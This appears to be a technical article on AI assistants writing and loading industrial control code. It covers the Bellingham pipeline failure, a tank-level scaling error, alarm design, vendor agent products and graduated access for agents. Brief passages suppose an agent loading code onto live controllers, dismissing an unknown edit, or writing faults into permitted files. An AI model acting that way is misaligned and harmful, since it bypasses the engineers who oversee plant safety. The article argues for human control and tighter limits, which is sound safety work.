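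The database work was one of five causes the investigators named. Builders had gouged the pipe in 1994 while working on a water treatment plant, and the pipe's owner, Olympic Pipe Line Company, had not inspected their work properly. Olympic later misjudged inspection results that showed the damage, and never dug up the pipe to look. It opened the Bayview terminal without testing the safety devices under realistic conditions. It also failed to find out why the terminal's inlet valve had closed 41 times in about six months.

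The untested safety devices included a relief valve that the supplier had wrongly set to open at 100 pounds per square inch. A mechanic replaced its spring with one that turned out to be identical, raised the setting, and tested the small pilot valve that triggers the relief valve. The pilot opened at the right pressure each time, but after the accident investigators found that the mechanic had compressed the spring too far for the pilot to work reliably. A site acceptance test therefore has to operate the whole device under conditions close to those it works in. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* asked regulators to explain this to pipeline companies.

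The NTSB concluded that the database records had "likely" caused the SCADA slowdown, which began minutes after the administrator entered them and ended once a supervisor deleted them. It also concluded that a working SCADA system would probably have let the controller prevent the pressure rise. In the 41 earlier closures, controllers had always kept the pressure below the level it reached that day. But Olympic and one of its owners, Equilon, later tested the system with the software supplier, and repeatedly entering faulty records did not reproduce the slowdown. Nobody found the exact fault. The accident is good evidence that people should not develop on a live SCADA computer, but it is not evidence about AI, since a person made the change by hand.

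The new records did not control anything. An engineer who asks an assistant for a report or a history table should therefore check both that the code cannot write to a controller and that it cannot slow down the computer operators depend on. The NTSB recommended doing such work on a separate off-line computer and having trained people review the test results before anything goes onto the live one.

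Olympic's staff also shared a single login with full administrator rights, so nobody could tell from the records who had done what, and one user's task could take all the computer's resources. An agent working on a SCADA system should have its own account, with limits on what it may change and how much of the computer's resources it may use.

### One scaling error, from raw count to late valve

A SCADA tag links a name such as "Tank 3 level" to a place in a controller's memory. If a list of 200 tags slips by one row, each tag shows its neighbour's reading, and every value looks plausible. AI assistants speed up this kind of bulk work. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the company's agent can configure devices in bulk from an uploaded spreadsheet. Engineers can check for this error by changing one signal at its source and confirming that only the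 right number on the screen changes.

A correctly mapped tag can still show the wrong level. Suppose the petrol tank is 10 metres tall and its transmitter measures pressure at the bottom. The transmitter sends a count of 0 when the tank is empty and 27,648 at the pressure of 10 metres of water. An assistant that knows only the tank's height and the count range writes:

```
Level := INT_TO_REAL(Count) / 27648.0 * 100.0;
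```

This is right for water. Petrol weighs about 0.74 times as much, so it presses less hard on the transmitter:

| True level | Count | Displayed level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,230 | 37.0% |
| 80% | 16,368 | 59.2% |
| 95% | 19,437 | 70.3% |
| 100% | 20,460 | 74.0% |

Filling should stop when the reading reaches 80%, but the reading stays below 80% even when the tank is full. The valve therefore stays open until the independent switch trips at 95%. The tank in the earlier examples holds 900 cubic metres and fills at 15 cubic metres a minute, so the switch trips nine minutes after filling should have stopped. Petrol keeps flowing in while the valve shuts.

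Several sensible tests would miss this error. Applying the full-scale electrical signal to the input gives exactly 100%. So does filling the new tank with water, a common way to check for leaks. Only a dip measurement in petrol exposes the error. Dividing by 0.74 as well corrects it, but petrol's density varies with blend and temperature, so a gauge that does not depend on density may be preferable.

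Where the correction is made also matters. If an operator reports that the screen reads low, an assistant asked to fix the display might divide by 0.74 in the SCADA software. The screen would then be right, but the PLC would still be comparing the uncorrected 59.2 with 80. The PLC should convert each measurement once, and every screen and alarm should use the result.

Staff might also get used to resetting the trip after each delivery, much as the closing valve at Bayview became routine. The trip would then be serving as the normal control. The trip switch in section three fails dangerously about once in 100 years. If every delivery relied on it, the first delivery after a failure would overflow the tank, causing about 0.01 overflows a year. That is 200 times the tolerable rate, assuming the high-level alarm uses the same transmitter.

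### Alarms, screens and commands

ISA-18.2, the main standard for alarms in process plants, treats an alarm as a sign of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from an operator. A team therefore records each alarm's cause, its consequence, the required action and the time the operator has to respond before configuring it. An assistant can draft hundreds of alarms from a tag list, but the list doesn't include those response times.

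Suppose the tank's operator needs five minutes to notice the alarm, decide what to do and get the valve shut. In that time 75 cubic metres flow in, or 8.3% of the tank, so the alarm must sound by about 86.7% for the operator to act before the level reaches the 95% switch. A round figure such as 90% would look just as reasonable in a draft but would leave only three minutes.

Too many alarms can be as harmful as a late one. Under the standard's rough guide, an operator can handle about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than ten in ten minutes count as a flood. If a pump station loses power and each of its 40 signals has its own alarm, all 40 may sound for a problem that needs one action.

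ISA-101 covers the design of operator screens. It calls for a plant to settle its general principles and a style guide before anyone draws individual screens, so an assistant should receive both. Many plants that follow it use muted colours for normal equipment and keep bright ones for abnormal conditions. A new screen with bright green pumps can make a red alarm harder to see.

A screen can also show old data as if it were current. Suppose the link to the PLC drops when the tank is at 62%. The PLC later stops filling correctly at 80%, but the screen still shows 62%. An operator might conclude that the pump has failed and start another. A common remedy is a counter that the PLC increases every second. If the SCADA software stops receiving new counts, it marks every value from that PLC as stale. This detects a dead link, but a stuck transmitter needs a separate alarm because the PLC keeps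 counting.

When an operator clicks "close" for a valve, the screen should show that the request was sent, and should show "closed" only when a switch on the valve confirms it. If the valve normally takes 30 seconds to close, an alarm after 40 seconds can alert the operator that it has not closed. Commands should also expire, because a "start pump" request held up for ten minutes in a frozen computer may arrive when the pipeline can no longer accept the flow. Separate "open" and "close" commands are safer than one button that reverses the current state, since an impatient operator may click that button twice and undo the command.

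### What current products let an assistant do

The Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent works inside TIA Portal, the company's engineering software. It writes and adapts PLC code, generates tests, builds operator screens, and configures drives and networks. After a pilot with more than 100 companies, Siemens claims that the agent completes tasks two to five times faster than manual work, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality", but does not define how it measured quality. Siemens also promises "validated" logic in its launch announcement, but this only means that the agent checks its own output before presenting it for review, not that anyone has validated the installed function as the safety standards require.

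Siemens expects engineers to review the agent's output, and its product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, does not list loading code into a controller among the agent's capabilities. Siemens also warns users that it cannot guarantee correct code, according to Antomatix's blog post *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*. In November 2026 Siemens (2026) extended the agent to SIMATIC PCS 7, a control system for chemical plants and similar sites. Siemens says the tool is only for engineering and does not intervene in running plants, according to TMTPost's Chinese news item *西门子Eigen工程智能体付费许可数量三个月增长逾两倍，拓展至化工和制药行业* (2026).

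Rockwell's FactoryTalk Conductor passes a plain-language request between several of the company's tools, including its programming software, an emulated controller and a machine simulator. *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes agents that Rockwell has verified and others that customers can build, but doesn't mention any point where a person must approve the result. In April, Rockwell Automation (2026) claimed that its agents and simulated machines could deliver a "fully tested controller project before any hardware is deployed". Such tests can support a factory acceptance test but can't replace the site test, because the wiring and valves don't exist yet.

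Rockwell and the chip maker NVIDIA demonstrated Conductor in a setup that denies an agent all access except to approved files, systems and network destinations. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) reports that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety, that nothing in the demonstration indicated automatic loading into a live controller, and that sales should begin in the first quarter of 2027. An access list like this can keep an agent from reaching a live PLC, but the agent could still write the order fault into a file it is allowed to edit.

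KUKA has built a version of SemaPLC, the agent with the strict completion gate, into its iiQWorks engineering software. *SemaPLC* cites internal project reports of an average 45% cut in PLC development time. One KUKA engineer describes finishing a customer's programs in a day, ready for use on site after a holiday, but the account does not cover commissioning. The system leaves final acceptance to plant tests and commissioning led by engineers.

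SemaPLC's tools can load a program, start it and force its inputs, because the agent has to run a test copy to pass its own check. The same functions would be dangerous on a live controller, which might differ from the test controller only in its network address. A site that uses such an agent should put its test controllers on a network with no route to the plant.

| Product | State in early December 2026 | Published role for people | Loading |
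|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Eigen | On sale | Review the output | Not a listed function |
| Rockwell Conductor | Demonstrated; not yet on sale | No approval step named; access only to approved resources in the demonstration | No automatic live loading shown |
| KUKA iiQWorks with SemaPLC | In use on internal projects | Lead commissioning and acceptance | Loads test copies |

### Graduated access

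The German research organisation Fraunhofer has built a prototype that loads code onto live equipment, with an engineer in control of each step. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* defines four levels of access. At the first level, the assistant only answers questions. At the second, it writes code on request. At the third, it compiles the code when the engineer tells it to, and at the fourth, it can load the code onto the PLC once the engineer confirms.

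The demonstration used a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The assistant had the machine's signal list, labels and existing code, but the researchers still had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran. The engineer asked for a sequence of discs, compiled the code, asked for a change, compiled again and loaded the result. The published exchange shows no simulation or test between the last compilation and the load. During loading, the engineer also chose to clear the controller's latches and stored values. Clearing them does little harm on a disc sorter but could erase a stored trip on the tank.

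The separate confirmation for loading is the best part of the design. Its weak point is that it goes straight from compiling to loading, since about one in eight programs that compiled in CycleBench was wrong. The researchers say that judging whether code works requires tests with real hardware or an expert's review. They have tried the system on one plant and plan a quantitative evaluation.

A plant could keep the idea and add the missing stages:

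| Access | What the agent may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Explain the program | It reads a copy of the project, with a current signal list |
| Code | Edit a working copy | People have approved the requirement and its limits |
| Compile | Run the compiler and repair errors | The compiler has no route to a controller |
| Test | Load and run a test controller | No live equipment is connected, and plant addresses are out of reach |
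| Load a stopped process | Prepare the request and compare file versions | A person completes steps 1 to 4 above and starts the load |
| Change a running controller | Prepare a list of differences only | A person has shown that stopping is more dangerous, and has rehearsed the change |

### Should an agent load code at all?

There is a reasonable case for letting an AI agent install changes. People load the wrong version, pick the wrong controller from a list, or skip the backup at the end of a long shift. A water company with 300 similar pumping stations has to repeat the same steps 300 times. An agent could take each backup, compare the checksums, record every action, and quickly restore the old program if a check failed.

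A fixed script can do almost all of this, though, and it does the same thing every time. The agent adds judgement about unexpected situations, but an unexpected situation during loading is a reason to stop and call a person. An agent that finds an unknown edit in the live controller might dismiss it as unimportant. It also can't see whether someone is working on the valve.

The time saved is also small. KUKA estimates that programming and debugging a typical custom project takes about one person-month. Cutting that by 45% would save roughly nine working days, all before the program is loaded onto a live controller, a step that takes a few minutes to start.

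An agent should be free to load programs onto test controllers, but it should never load them onto live ones. To update a live controller, a person at the site should start a fixed script that accepts only a program with the approved checksum, and the agent should have no password that would let it bypass the script. This goes further than the CISA guidance, which asks for points where a person can intervene. Having the agent wait for a person to click "confirm" is weaker, because someone who has confirmed 50 harmless loads may not read the next one.

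### Accidents and AI-written control code

The overflows at Buncefield and Taum Sauk and the rupture at Bellingham all happened before language models could write control programs. None of the benchmarks or product announcements described above reports an accident or near miss traced to AI-written control code, but they aren't accident registers or surveys of plants, so they don't rule one out.

Even if there had truly been no accidents, that would be weak evidence of safety at this stage. Suppose an assistant drafted the trips for 1,000 tanks, 5% of the trips were faulty and never acted, and each tank needed its trip once a century on average. The expected number of overflows would be 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The chance of no overflow in the first two years would be about 37%, even with 50 faulty trips in service.

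An accident might also happen without anyone connecting it to an assistant. PLC code doesn't show who wrote it, and an engineer who accepts a draft is recorded as its author. Because Olympic used a shared login, the NTSB had no record of who had done what on the SCADA computer. To help future investigators, a plant can store the backup with the model version, the request, the original draft, later edits and the name of whoever loaded the program. It should also log near misses, such as a trip that failed to act in a test or a valve that opened after an online change, and note whether an assistant wrote the logic.
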